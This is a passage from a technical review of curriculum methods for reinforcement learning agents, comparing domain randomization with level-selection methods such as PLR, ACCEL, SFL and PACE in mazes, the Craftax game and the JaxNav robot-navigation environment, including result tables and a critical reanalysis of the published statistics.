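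Faster software has since let researchers repeat the comparison with far more tuning. In ordinary mazes, PLR and ACCEL lead DR by much less than before, often by no more than the margin of error. Larger leads come from newer scores, or from tasks whose random generator rarely produces useful levels.

### Training on a single chip

In 2021, a domain randomization run of 250 million steps took about 40 hours. The mazes ran on ordinary processors and the neural network on a graphics chip (GPU), so data had to move between them at every step. Two libraries, minimax (2023) and JaxUED, run the mazes and the whole training loop on the GPU. Both use JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs, so one GPU can run hundreds or thousands of mazes at once.

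Rutherford and colleagues report a DR run of 28 minutes on one GPU. Their settings imply about 295 million steps, so each step was roughly 100 times as fast as in 2021, though newer hardware accounts for part of the speedup. Ten runs of each of the six methods they timed would take about 31 hours in total, less than a single DR run took in 2021.

The speed matters most for tuning. Rutherford and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for PLR and 90 for ACCEL, with three runs each. At the 2021 speed, the 270 ACCEL runs would have occupied one machine for about 15 months. The learning algorithm's settings came from a search with DR on a robot-navigation task, and they worked about as well in mazes as JaxUED's own settings.

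According to Monette and colleagues, the JaxUED experiments suggested that DR can compete with other UED methods in simple environments. The later maze studies below all build on JaxUED, so they aren't fully independent, and an error in the shared code could affect them all.

### Mazes with up to 60 walls

Rutherford and colleagues trained agents on mazes with up to 60 walls, with 10 runs per method. They compared DR, the plain and robust forms of PLR and ACCEL, and their own method, SFL. SFL trains on a mix of unselected random mazes and random mazes chosen for their high measured learnability. On the eight hand-designed mazes that come with JaxUED, most methods did about equally well.

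SFL was clearly ahead on the worst cases in the CVaR evaluation. The random test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes, so DR had trained on the test distribution. Every method solved most of these mazes, and the methods differed only on the hardest ones.

SFL also used much more simulation than the others. After every 100 updates, the agent plays 25,000 random mazes for 2,000 steps each so that SFL can score them. This adds up to about 2.25 billion steps over a run, more than seven times the number the agent learns from. On a GPU the scoring adds little time, because the mazes run in parallel and the agent doesn't learn from them. It took 2.2 seconds out of every 38, and SFL's total running time was almost the same as DR's, so the comparison is fair in computing time but not in simulated steps.

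In a second evaluation, the random test mazes had at most 30 walls. All methods performed nearly equally, with the robust forms of PLR and ACCEL slightly ahead on the very worst mazes. Rutherford and colleagues attribute the similar results to the low number of walls, since a maze with few walls can't be very complex.

This is compatible with the 2021 finding that selection helped most when mazes had few walls, because Jiang and colleagues changed the number of walls in training, while Rutherford and colleagues changed it only in the test. A DR agent trained in sparse mazes gets no practice in corridors, but it doesn't need that practice to solve sparse test mazes.

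Two smaller experiments suggest possible reasons why PLR did no better. Replacing MaxMC with learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL improved their results, so the score was at least part of the problem. Training SFL on an equal mixture of selected and unselected mazes worked slightly better than training it on selected mazes alone. Robust PLR assumes the opposite, that learning from unselected levels does harm, but the difference here was small and based on three runs per setting.

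### Selecting by true regret

In mazes, researchers can test directly whether poor regret estimates hold these methods back. A program that sees the whole map can find the shortest route to the goal, which gives the best possible return without training another agent. In 2025, Monette and colleagues ran their method, NCC, with true regret calculated this way as the score. NCC learns how often to sample each stored level.

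NCC outperformed DR, PLR and SFL on the hand-designed mazes, over 10 runs per method. In the CVaR evaluation, NCC with true regret did much better than every other method, including NCC with learnability. This is good evidence that training on high-regret levels can produce the robustness that the theory predicts, at least when the regret is exact.

Accurate scores weren't enough on their own, though. Monette and colleagues also gave PLR true regret and saw no improvement over MaxMC, so they kept MaxMC in the published comparison. Something else in NCC must have contributed, and the sampling method is only one candidate. NCC's agents also trained with four times the learning rate of the DR and PLR agents, passed over each batch of data once instead of four times, and used a different optimizer. The comparison has no DR agent trained with NCC's settings, so it can't show how much of NCC's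 lead comes from the choice of levels.

The result is also hard to use elsewhere. Mazes were the only one of their three test environments where true regret was available.

### PACE scores levels by how much the agent changes

PACE, published in 2026, scores a level by how far one training update on it would move the agent's weights, and does not use regret. Yuan and colleagues argue that a large change means the agent is learning a lot from that level.

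Their argument goes as follows. Let J(θ) be the agent's expected return on one level when its weights are θ. A plain gradient step of size α changes the weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} = \alpha\,\nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

For a small step, the gain in return is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in weights. The gradient equals the change divided by α, so

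$$J(\theta_{\text{new}}) - J(\theta_{\text{old}}) \approx \nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}})^{\top}(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side is the PACE score. To compute it, PACE runs the agent on a new random maze, makes a provisional update, measures how far the weights moved and discards the update. Otherwise, PACE works like robust PLR.

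A simple case connects this score to learnability. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, gets a return R of 1 or 0, and predicts p correctly. An update from a single episode moves the weights by α(R − p)g, where g is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. If g has the same length in successful and failed episodes, the average score is

$$\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert^2\left[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\right] = \alpha\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,p(1-p).$$

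In this case, PACE ranks levels by learnability multiplied by a factor for how sensitive the agent's choices are to its weights. It doesn't need a separate estimate of the success rate, but the score from a single episode is noisy.

The actual update differs from the one in the derivation. It makes five passes over the data and caps the size of the gradient, which makes very useful and moderately useful levels look more alike. The score also measures only the size of the change, so a lucky episode can score highly without improving the agent. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation, not an exact account of training.

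### PACE and the older methods on 12 mazes

Each method had 10 training runs of about 246 million steps, and its agents were tested on 12 mazes. The table gives mean solve rates and the published 95% confidence intervals for the IQM. "PLR" is the plain form with its original score.

| Test maze | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
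| SixteenRooms, fewer doors | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Crossing | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| FourRooms | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SmallCorridor | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Labyrinth | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Maze | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
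| Maze2 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Maze3 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| PerfectMaze, medium | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.599 | 0.701 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.828 |
| IQM | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Interval for the IQM | 0.44–0.84 | 0.61–0.95 | 0.52–0.91 | 0.48–0.94 | 0.80–1.00 |

The intervals for DR and the three older methods overlap widely. ACCEL and robust PLR have the same mean, 0.05 above DR. DR scores higher than ACCEL on six of the 12 mazes, so a different selection of mazes could easily put DR ahead of ACCEL.

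But overlapping intervals don't prove that the methods are equal, because these intervals seem to reflect differences between mazes rather than between training runs. DR's average shortfall from a perfect score is 0.40, with a published interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The spread of its 12 maze scores alone would produce an interval of almost exactly that width. All methods face the same mazes, so this spread is little help in judging which method is better.

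The variation across the 10 runs on each maze is a better guide. It gives a standard error of between 0.02 and 0.09 for each method's mean, depending on how strongly an agent's results on different mazes are correlated. The leads of ACCEL and robust PLR over DR are at most about 1.3 times their standard errors. Plain PLR's lead of 0.10 is between 0.8 and 2.6 times its standard error. PACE's lead of 0.23 is at least 2.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

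Tuning may account for part of PACE's lead. Yuan and colleagues chose its buffer size, replay probability and temperature from a grid of 210 combinations, using the same 12 mazes to compare them. DR has none of these settings. Random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, which weren't in the tuning set, provide a partial check. PACE's agents solved 72.3% of them, well above every baseline.

DR's training mazes were also unusually difficult. Yuan and colleagues' generator leaves only about 55% of the tiles open. In a large random grid, the open tiles break up into separate pockets once fewer than about 59% are open. The change is more gradual on a 13-by-13 grid, but many of these mazes probably have a goal that the agent can't reach. DR trains on all of these unsolvable mazes, while the other methods can filter them out.

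### A regret estimate based on disappointment

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026), Mead and colleagues try to estimate regret better instead of replacing it as Yuan and colleagues did. They argue that PVL measures the wrong kind of prediction error, because it is high when the agent does better than predicted, whereas on a difficult level the agent should do worse than predicted.

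Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), measures how far an episode falls short of its most promising moment. Let E_k be the return from step t as it looks k steps later, which is the reward collected in between plus the predicted value of the new position:

$$E_k = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(o_{t+k}), \qquad G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0\le k\le n} E_k - E_n.$$

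If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are exact, a policy can achieve the highest of these values by repeating the agent's first k moves and continuing from there. The gap G is therefore a cautious estimate of what the agent lost. MNA averages the gap over different values of n and all steps of the episode. It sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level, because overoptimistic predictions could otherwise give a high score to a maze with a sealed-off goal.

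In the example of mazes B and C, the agent solves B half the time and C every time, but can't tell them apart. MNA correctly ranks B first, while the older scores, PVL and MaxMC, do not. With the same prediction of 0.75 for both mazes, MNA is 0.75 for each failed attempt and 0 for each success, which averages 0.375 for B and 0 for C.

Mead and colleagues also propose DEGen, a generator that fills in each part of a maze only when the agent first sees it. DEGen can get a reward for each group of tiles, based on what the agent does next, which eases the credit-assignment problem of PAIRED's generator.

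### Keys, boxes and labyrinths

The study tested these ideas on three tasks, with eight runs per method. The first uses ordinary mazes with 13 by 13 free tiles. The second adds a key and a locked door, and its test mazes can only be solved with the key. The third is based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. Training lasted 30,000 updates, which for DR is about 3.9 billion steps on the listed settings, 16 times as many as in the PACE experiment.

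The table gives mean solve rates, with the eight ordinary test mazes split into three labyrinths and five others.

| Method and score | Labyrinths | Other mazes | All ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR, PVL | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
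| PLR, MNA | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

In ordinary mazes, PLR with MaxMC led DR by 0.07, about 1.2 times the error of the difference. With MNA, PLR's lead rose to 0.16, about three times the error. Almost all of the difference comes from the labyrinths, which are versions of the same spiral. DR solved 95% of the other five mazes, so no method could beat it there by more than 5 points.

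The methods differ much more on the key mazes. PLR did far worse than DR with either of the older scores, PVL and MaxMC, but far better with MNA. Only a small share of random mazes require the key, and PVL and MaxMC apparently don't identify them. If these scores favour mazes without a useful key, PLR will train its agent on even fewer key mazes than DR does, which would hurt its performance. Mead and colleagues describe SFL as performing poorly on this task, but at 0.68 it still beat DR and PLR with either older score.

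The gap is largest in Sokoban, where DR never solved a test puzzle and ACCEL with MaxMC solved half of its attempts. A single unreachable box or target makes a puzzle impossible, and the random generator places up to 10 boxes, so most of DR's training puzzles have no solution. ACCEL's edits can add or remove one box with its target, so puzzles can grow gradually from solvable ones. MNA left PLR's score unchanged and lowered ACCEL's from 0.51 to 0.21, so it isn't better on every task.

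DEGen had the highest mean in both maze tasks, but only with MNA as the generator's reward. With PVL or MaxMC, it matched DR at best and usually did worse. It also took about 26 hours per run, compared with 11 for DR and 7 for PLR. It is odd that PLR ran faster than DR if both made the same number of updates, as the study states. PLR may have learned from fewer batches, which would make its lead with MNA more impressive.

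Randomly generated mazes are less likely to require the key as training mazes get larger. With 17 by 17 tiles, DEGen and PLR with MNA scored 0.78 and 0.77 on the key test. With 21 by 21 tiles, DEGen scored 0.80, while PLR fell to 0.43 and ACCEL to 0.31. These two experiments have no DR baseline, so they show that filtering random mazes gets harder with size, but not whether it still works better than training on unfiltered ones.

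### How the picture from 2020 to 2022 changed

The reruns most clearly contradict the 2020 claim that random mazes can't prepare an agent for structured ones. DR never solved Labyrinth in 2020, and solved it 20% of the time in 2021 after training on sparse mazes. It reached 51% in Mead and colleagues' experiment and 68% in the PACE experiment.

The ranking of the regret-based methods has also become less clear. Robust PLR led DR by about 0.2 in 2021 but by 0.05 in the PACE experiment, where plain PLR had a higher mean than Robust PLR. ACCEL's advantage over PLR in ordinary mazes has shrunk to between 0 and 0.03 when both use MaxMC. Its advantage remains large when levels include keys and boxes. Useful levels are rare there, as they are on walking terrain, and small edits can preserve what makes them useful.

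The reason the gaps shrank is less certain. The later experiments generally used more walls, and some trained for much longer. Both changes had already helped DR in 2021. Rutherford, Monette, Yuan and their colleagues all allowed more than the 25 wall placements of the 2021 comparison, so their results don't rule out a large gain from selection when random mazes are sparse.

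## Craftax from 2024

In sparse mazes and on walking terrain, the random generator rarely produces levels that a beginner can learn much from, so a filter has many levels to remove. In the survival game Craftax, almost every random world is playable and worth exploring. Most filters improve little on domain randomization there, and several do worse.

### The game

Craftax resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft seen from above. The agent starts in a landscape of grass, trees, lakes and mountains, and has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off enemies. It makes a table and a first pickaxe from wood, uses the pickaxe to mine stone, and uses stone tools to mine iron. Ladders lead down through eight more floors, each with its own terrain and creatures, to a final fight. At each step the agent sees an area of 9 by 11 tiles around it and chooses one of 43 actions.

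The *Craftax* paper defines 65 achievements, such as defeating a zombie or making a diamond sword. Each earns a reward once per episode, from 1 point for basic achievements to 8 for the hardest, for a total of 226 points. The agent also loses 0.1 points for each point of damage and regains them when it heals. In early experiments every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they died there quickly.

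One of the game's developers, who knew all its rules and could pause freely, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in one run. After a billion steps, which would take a person over six years of continuous play, standard agents do most of the basic tasks and often enter the first dungeon floor, but almost never reach the second, the Gnomish Mines. In a separate experiment, training for ten billion steps barely improved the result.

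### Worlds made from noise

Craftax generates its surface with Perlin noise, a standard method for making smooth random landscapes. The algorithm assigns a random direction to each point of a coarse grid and blends the directions of neighbouring points to get a height for every tile in between. The game then turns ranges of these heights into water, grass or rock. A level is one generated world, which the UED experiments represent as a list of the angles of these random directions. The rules, recipes and rewards are the same in every world.

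ACCEL needs a way to edit these worlds, and *Craftax* tests three, all of which change only the surface:

- *Noise* adds a random number to each angle, which reshapes the landscape.
- *Swap* exchanges two tiles, at least one of them in the 16 by 16 area where the agent starts.
- *Restricted swap* exchanges only tiles that plausibly replace each other, such as stone and ore, or grass and trees.

Repeated edits don't make Craftax levels progressively harder as they could on walking terrain, where they could raise a stump from ankle height to a serious obstacle. Moving a tree doesn't change what an agent needs to make iron armour, and no edit changes the lower floors, where the hardest achievements are.

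Long episodes also complicate scoring. In a maze, the agent can finish an episode before learning from it, and the level can be scored at the same time. A Craftax episode can last thousands of steps, so the experiments cap it at 4,096 steps, update the agent every 64 steps, and score the world at the end using the whole episode. With 1,024 worlds running in parallel, each batch takes about 4.2 million steps. A billion steps therefore cover about 238 batches, or about 244,000 different worlds under DR.

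### The 2024 comparison

The *Craftax* paper compared DR, plain PLR, robust PLR and the three versions of ACCEL, using 10 training runs of a billion steps for each method. It tested the agents on 20 fixed worlds from the ordinary generator. It reports the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

Plain PLR performed best and was the only method significantly better than DR. Robust PLR and ACCEL with noise or restricted swaps performed about as well as DR, and ACCEL with free swaps performed worst. In the 2021 mazes and on the race tracks, by contrast, robust PLR, which learns only from replayed levels, had done better than plain PLR.

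The paper gives two reasons for the reversal. Random Craftax worlds are consistently solvable and of good quality, so learning from unselected ones does no harm. Robust PLR also makes fewer updates in the same number of steps. The second effect should be modest, since robust PLR replayed stored worlds 80% of the time at the chosen settings and so lost about a fifth of its updates. In the mazes, it lost about half and still performed better.

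ACCEL's agents did better on the worlds it replayed than on ordinary ones, which offers a more specific explanation for its poor results. With free swaps, agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on replayed worlds, but in only 7% on ordinary ones. With restricted swaps, they reached the Gnomish Mines in 1% of episodes on replayed worlds and almost never on ordinary ones. Both versions also earned significantly higher returns on the replayed worlds. The paper suggests that the edited worlds may simply be easier, with more resources near the start, and its pictures of stored worlds show this clustering.

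All the filters scored levels with MaxMC, which probably led the agent to practise in richer worlds than those in the test. MaxMC depends on the best return so far on a level. The best possible return is close to 1 in every maze, but in Craftax it depends on what the agent finds. A diamond beside the starting point can produce one very good episode, and so a high score, even though the agent has little to learn from picking it up.

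### Learnability for graded rewards

The learnability score, p(1−p), needs a success rate, but a Craftax episode has no single success or failure. Monette and colleagues therefore generalized the score to returns of any size. The agent plays each level λ several times, which gives a mean return μ_λ and a standard deviation σ_λ. Let μ be the average of the μ_λ over the stored levels and σ² their variance. The score is

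$$s(\lambda) = \sigma_\lambda \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_\lambda \mid \mu, \sigma^2),$$

where 𝒩 is the height at μ_λ of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ².

The first factor favours levels where the agent's returns vary a lot. The second is a correction, because Monette's team found that in several domains returns also vary a lot on levels where the agent does very badly. Suppose the mean returns of the stored worlds average 28, with a standard deviation of 4. A world with a mean of 28 and a spread of 5 keeps its full weight. A world with a mean of 20 and a spread of 8 is two standard deviations below the average, so its score is multiplied by about 0.14 relative to the first. The first world therefore scores nearly five times as high as the second, although its returns vary less.

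When the outcome is success or failure, the spread is the square root of p(1−p) and the bell curve is centred on the agent's average success rate instead of one half, so the formula doesn't reduce exactly to p(1−p). It would partly steer an agent that solves 90% of its levels towards levels it already solves about 90% of the time. The score is also meant for deterministic environments, but creatures in Craftax behave partly at random, so some of the spread reflects luck.

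In Craftax, SFL and Monette and colleagues' own method, NCC, both beat PLR with MaxMC, the best method of 2024, over 10 runs when they used the new score. The two performed about equally well, which the team attributes to the shared score. But SFL and NCC also shared learning settings that differed from those of PLR and DR, including half the learning rate and a longer horizon for future rewards, and some of the gain could come from these settings. NCC with learnability took about 5.6 hours per run, compared with 3.5 for DR.

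NCC did better in Craftax when it never replaced its stored levels. It drew 4,000 random worlds at the start and only changed how often the agent visited each one. In a game where useful worlds were rare, most of those 4,000 would be useless and the agent would need a steady supply of new ones. Monette's team also concludes that replacing levels may be unnecessary where good ones are common.

### The test worlds come from the training distribution

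Monette and colleagues note in a footnote that DR's training worlds in Craftax come from the same distribution as the test worlds. The *Craftax* paper also gives this as part of the reason why DR did well. In the maze and racing experiments, by contrast, agents trained on random levels were tested on hand-designed mazes or Formula One circuits.

This favours random sampling because the test measures what DR optimizes, the average return over the generator's worlds. A filter changes the weights in that average. If it shows the agent twice as many worlds with lakes near the start, behaviour that works well near lakes counts for more in training than in the test.

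The argument is strongest for an agent that has nearly finished learning. The Craftax agents earn only around an eighth of the available points, so a filter still has plenty of room to outperform domain randomization by speeding up learning, as plain PLR did in 2024. The filters have not shown a hidden advantage in the worst cases either. Monette's team also ran the CVaR evaluation, and its results in Craftax roughly matched those of the ordinary evaluation.

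### PACE and an unexpected strongest baseline

The only full table of Craftax results for the older methods comes from the paper on PACE, a method that scores a level by how far an update on it moves the agent's weights. Yuan and colleagues trained 10 agents per method for about 1.07 billion steps and tested them on 20 randomly generated Craftax worlds, though they call this test "OOD" (out of distribution).

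The table below gives mean rewards. The last column divides each difference by the largest standard error that the published spread across runs allows.

| Method | Also learns from unselected worlds | Mean reward | Difference from DR | Difference divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | yes (all are unselected) | 27.7 | – | – |
| PLR | yes | 25.4 | −2.3 | at least 1.7 |
| Robust PLR | no | 23.8 | −3.9 | at least 2.9 |
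| ACCEL | no | 22.7 | −5.1 | at least 3.1 |
| PACE | yes | 31.2 | +3.5 | at least 2.8 |

DR beat all three older methods on 16 of the 20 worlds, and beat ACCEL on every one. PACE beat DR on 18. DR's differences from robust PLR, ACCEL and PACE are unlikely to be due to chance, at least on these worlds, but its lead over plain PLR is less certain. The comparison somewhat favours PACE, because its settings were tuned on the same 20 worlds used for the test.

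The paper's main text instead names robust PLR as the strongest baseline, with an IQM of 0.618 on a normalized scale, against 0.694 for PACE, and refers to an appendix table for the complete figures. In that table, robust PLR scores 0.409, DR 0.603 and PACE 0.750.

| Method | IQM, main text | IQM, appendix | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | not stated | 0.603 | 27.7 |
| PLR | not stated | 0.484 | 25.4 |
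| Robust PLR | 0.618 | 0.409 | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | not stated | 0.364 | 22.7 |
| PACE | 0.694 | 0.750 | 31.2 |

The appendix is almost certainly more reliable, because its figures agree with the rewards on the individual worlds. It also lists each method's average shortfall from a perfect normalized score, and the mean rewards reproduce all five shortfalls to within about 0.01 if a reward of about 13 counts as 0 and about 38 as 1. The main text's figures may come from an earlier set of runs or a different normalization. They give PACE a smaller lead over the best baseline than the appendix does (0.076 instead of 0.147), but they also obscure the fact that the best baseline was random sampling.

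Plain PLR beat DR in 2024 but lost to it here, possibly because of the choice of score. The *Craftax* paper tried MaxMC and PVL and settled on MaxMC. Yuan and colleagues used PVL for robust PLR and ACCEL, and the original PLR score for plain PLR. Their ACCEL also didn't learn from unselected worlds, whereas the 2024 versions did. The table therefore compares only these particular versions with DR, and a better-tuned PLR might well match the 2024 result.

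### Levels written by a language model

All the methods so far choose between landscapes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* lets a language model control much more than the landscape. In its method, DiCode, each level is a short Python program that sets the starting conditions, changes some of the rules and sets a goal. One program might start the agent on the surface with a stone pickaxe and a furnace nearby, with the goal of making iron armour. Another might start it near the ladder to the second floor, with weaker enemies.

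Writing a new level takes several steps:

1. DiCode picks an existing level that the agent completes at least half the time and whose earlier offspring, if any, are still too hard. Among these it prefers levels with high learnability.
2. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's current success rates, including those in the ordinary game, and describes a new level in words.
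3. The model turns the description into code, and a short trial run rejects programs that crash.
4. The agent trains on new levels, replayed older ones and the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the steps.

Finishing a goal ends the episode and gives the agent a bonus of at least twice its current return in the ordinary game. Without the bonus, agents ignored the goal and collected easy points, which made every level look harder than it was.

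The experiment has two random baselines. The one labelled DR draws a set of worlds, replays them for a while and then draws new ones, as in the earlier Craftax studies. The other uses a new random world for every episode, so it is also DR in the usual sense. All methods used the same agent, with a transformer as its memory, and trained for 2 billion steps in eight runs. The test covered 1,024 unseen ordinary worlds.

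Training on fresh random worlds was the strongest baseline, with a mean return of 41.59. Neither PLR nor SFL did better, although SFL made fewer updates because it uses part of the budget for scoring. DiCode reached 48.55, about 17% higher than training on random worlds. Its agents entered the Gnomish Mines in 32% of episodes, compared with 9% for the best baseline, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which no baseline did.

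Variants of the method show where the gain comes from. Errors are standard errors, and each variant had five runs.

| Training levels | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode, model with 235 billion parameters | 48.55 ± 0.49 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 ± 0.41 |
| Smaller model, 80 billion parameters | 45.88 ± 0.40 |
| Smaller model, 30 billion parameters | 44.38 ± 0.66 |
| Model sets only the goals | 42.82 ± 0.39 |
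| Fresh random worlds (baseline) | 41.59 |
| No information about the agent or the parent level | 41.12 ± 0.77 |

Worlds generated by a language model without information about the agent's progress work no better than random ones, so variety alone doesn't help. Setting goals without changing the starting conditions or rules adds only about a point. Most of the gain depends on starting the agent closer to what it can't yet do, much as an easy start accounted for a large part of ACCEL's lead on walking terrain. Choosing parent levels by learnability adds about two points to the mean, but removing it cut the success rate against gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6%.

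The comparison with DR is uneven in one respect, because DiCode draws on the language model's existing knowledge and on human knowledge of the game, supplied through its instructions, four hand-written starting levels and a purpose-built interface. PLR and SFL could choose only among random seeds.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, replaced the language model with hand-written rules. Their system saves agents' progress at the end of a training session, such as the tools they carry, and combines it with a newly generated world to make a starting point for practising one achievement. Some training always takes place in the ordinary game. After 2 billion steps, three runs averaged 46.70, compared with 41.91 for three runs on ordinary random worlds, a gap of about seven times its standard error. After 1 billion steps the gap was 2.1 points (38.7 against 36.6),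 about 1.3 times its standard error, so an experiment with the usual Craftax training budget might have missed the effect.

Zhu and colleagues also show that agents with nearly equal mean returns can behave very differently. Agents trained on two versions of a curriculum written by a smaller language model had mean returns of 43.9 and 44.0 over the last part of training, but they defeated gnome warriors in 15.1% and 1.6% of episodes. The Craftax comparisons between DR and the older filters mostly use mean rewards, so they could miss such differences, though none of those agents got far below the first dungeon floor.

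### Why filtering adds so little

The simplest explanation is that most random worlds are useful. This fits NCC's success with a fixed set of 4,000 worlds and the good results of methods that train on every world they play. A filter can remove unsolvable levels from mazes and Sokoban puzzles, but Craftax has few or none.

Even among useful worlds, choosing the best ones at each stage could still help. A second explanation is that each world contains tasks at every level of difficulty. A beginner learns to collect wood, and a better agent in the same world gets the wood quickly and spends the rest of the episode looking for iron or a ladder. The agent therefore moves on to harder tasks as it improves, without anyone changing the level. The seed affects how far away the iron is, but not the order in which the agent needs wood, stone and iron. This explanation best explains why changing the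 starting conditions helped so much when choosing between seeds didn't.

Craftax worlds differ in richness. In the results of Yuan and colleagues, DR's mean reward ranged from 19 on the poorest test world to 34 on the richest. PACE's lead of 3.5 points suggests that agents learn more from some worlds than from others, and that selection by the older scores missed those worlds. Since high returns are easier to get in rich worlds, MaxMC may mostly have measured richness.

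Discarded data explains less than it might appear from the table. The two methods that learned only from selected worlds came last in the PACE experiment, and the three that also learned from unselected ones came first. But plain PLR discards nothing and still scored below DR, so its selection must not have helped. In 2024, robust PLR lost about a fifth of its updates and still roughly matched DR.

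The filter's effect also looks small next to the effects of other choices. Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer agent on ordinary random worlds and got a return of 36.6 after about a billion steps, nearly 9 points above DR in the PACE experiment after a similar number of steps. That gap is more than twice PACE's lead over DR, though the network may not account for all of it, because the test worlds and several settings also differ.

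## Testing the regret estimates in robot navigation, 2024

Most filters may have had weak results in Craftax either because random worlds are already so useful that no filter can add much, or because the scores pick the wrong worlds. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues investigated the scores after finding that PLR and ACCEL did no better than DR at training four robots to cross a cluttered map. They measured the scores on levels with known success rates and found that both MaxMC and PVL were higher on levels the agent could already solve.

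### JaxNav

JaxNav, the environment built for this work, simulates wheeled robots in two dimensions. A robot 50 cm square has to reach a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map of 1-metre cells, up to 60% of which are walls. In a corridor one cell wide, the robot has 25 cm to spare on each side, similar to the clearance in the BARN Challenge, a yearly competition for real navigation robots.

The robot has no map. It receives the direction of the goal, its own speed, and distance readings in all directions from a simulated lidar (a laser scanner) with a range of 6 metres. Every tenth of a second it chooses a target forward speed of up to 1 metre per second and a target turning speed. It can't change either speed instantly, and a quarter turn takes at least 2.6 seconds.

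A robot earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. Smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and penalize delay and driving too close to obstacles. In the version with four robots, each has its own goal and must avoid the others. Each robot's reward is half its own score plus half the team's total.

Other researchers have since adopted the environment. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) uses it to test a learning algorithm.

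### One robot and four robots

The main test used 10,000 random levels, each with a route to the goal. For each pair of methods, Rutherford and colleagues published a grid showing how many levels fell at each combination of the two methods' solve rates, averaged over training runs (10 with one robot, five with four robots). Adding up these counts gives the number of levels that each method solved reliably or mostly failed. PLR and ACCEL here are the plain versions, which also learn from unselected levels.

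| Method | One robot, solved at least 90% of the time | One robot, solved less than half the time | Four robots, solved at least 90% of the time | Four robots, solved less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 9,386 | 327 | 7,096 | 249 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 9,625 | 165 | 6,843 | 277 |
| PLR, PVL | not given | not given | 6,507 | 349 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 9,459 | 187 | 4,943 | 667 |
| SFL | 9,797 | 70 | 8,284 | 77 |

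With four robots, all the regret-based methods did worse than DR. ACCEL was far behind, but PLR with MaxMC was only slightly behind, and that gap may be due to chance because the grids don't include error estimates. With one robot, PLR and ACCEL generally failed on about half as many levels as DR. The claim that leading UED methods fail to beat DR therefore applies only to the four-robot task.

The settings may explain part of the reversal. Rutherford and colleagues tuned every method on the one-robot task and reused the same settings for four robots. PLR and ACCEL have more settings than DR, so more could have transferred badly. The four-robot comparison also omitted the robust forms of both methods.

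Some of the remaining failures with four robots may be unavoidable. The test checked that each robot had a route to its goal with no other robots on the map, but robots can block one another in narrow corridors. The solve rates cluster around 50% and 75%, as expected if one or two of the four robots regularly fail on the same maps.

### Comparing the scores with success rates

To find out which levels the scores select, Rutherford and colleagues took the best one-robot agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. From these they chose 2,500, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, from 0–10% to 90–100%. They ran the agent again on these levels, for 512 steps in each of 10 parallel copies, and calculated the average MaxMC, PVL and learnability for each level.

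MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with it, but its values varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as levels it solved half the time. The correlation with success rate was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. The paper understates the MaxMC figure by calling the correlation "slight".

These correlations imply that, on solvable levels, the estimates tended to be lower where regret was higher. If only success counts, the regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the success rate. MaxMC's correlation of 0.61 with p therefore implies a correlation of −0.61 with regret. The calculation is approximate because the lowest band probably includes some maps without a route to the goal, where true regret is zero.

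The result also comes from a single trained agent, and another agent's value function could produce different correlations. The levels that the methods stored during training are therefore an important second check.

### What the buffers contained

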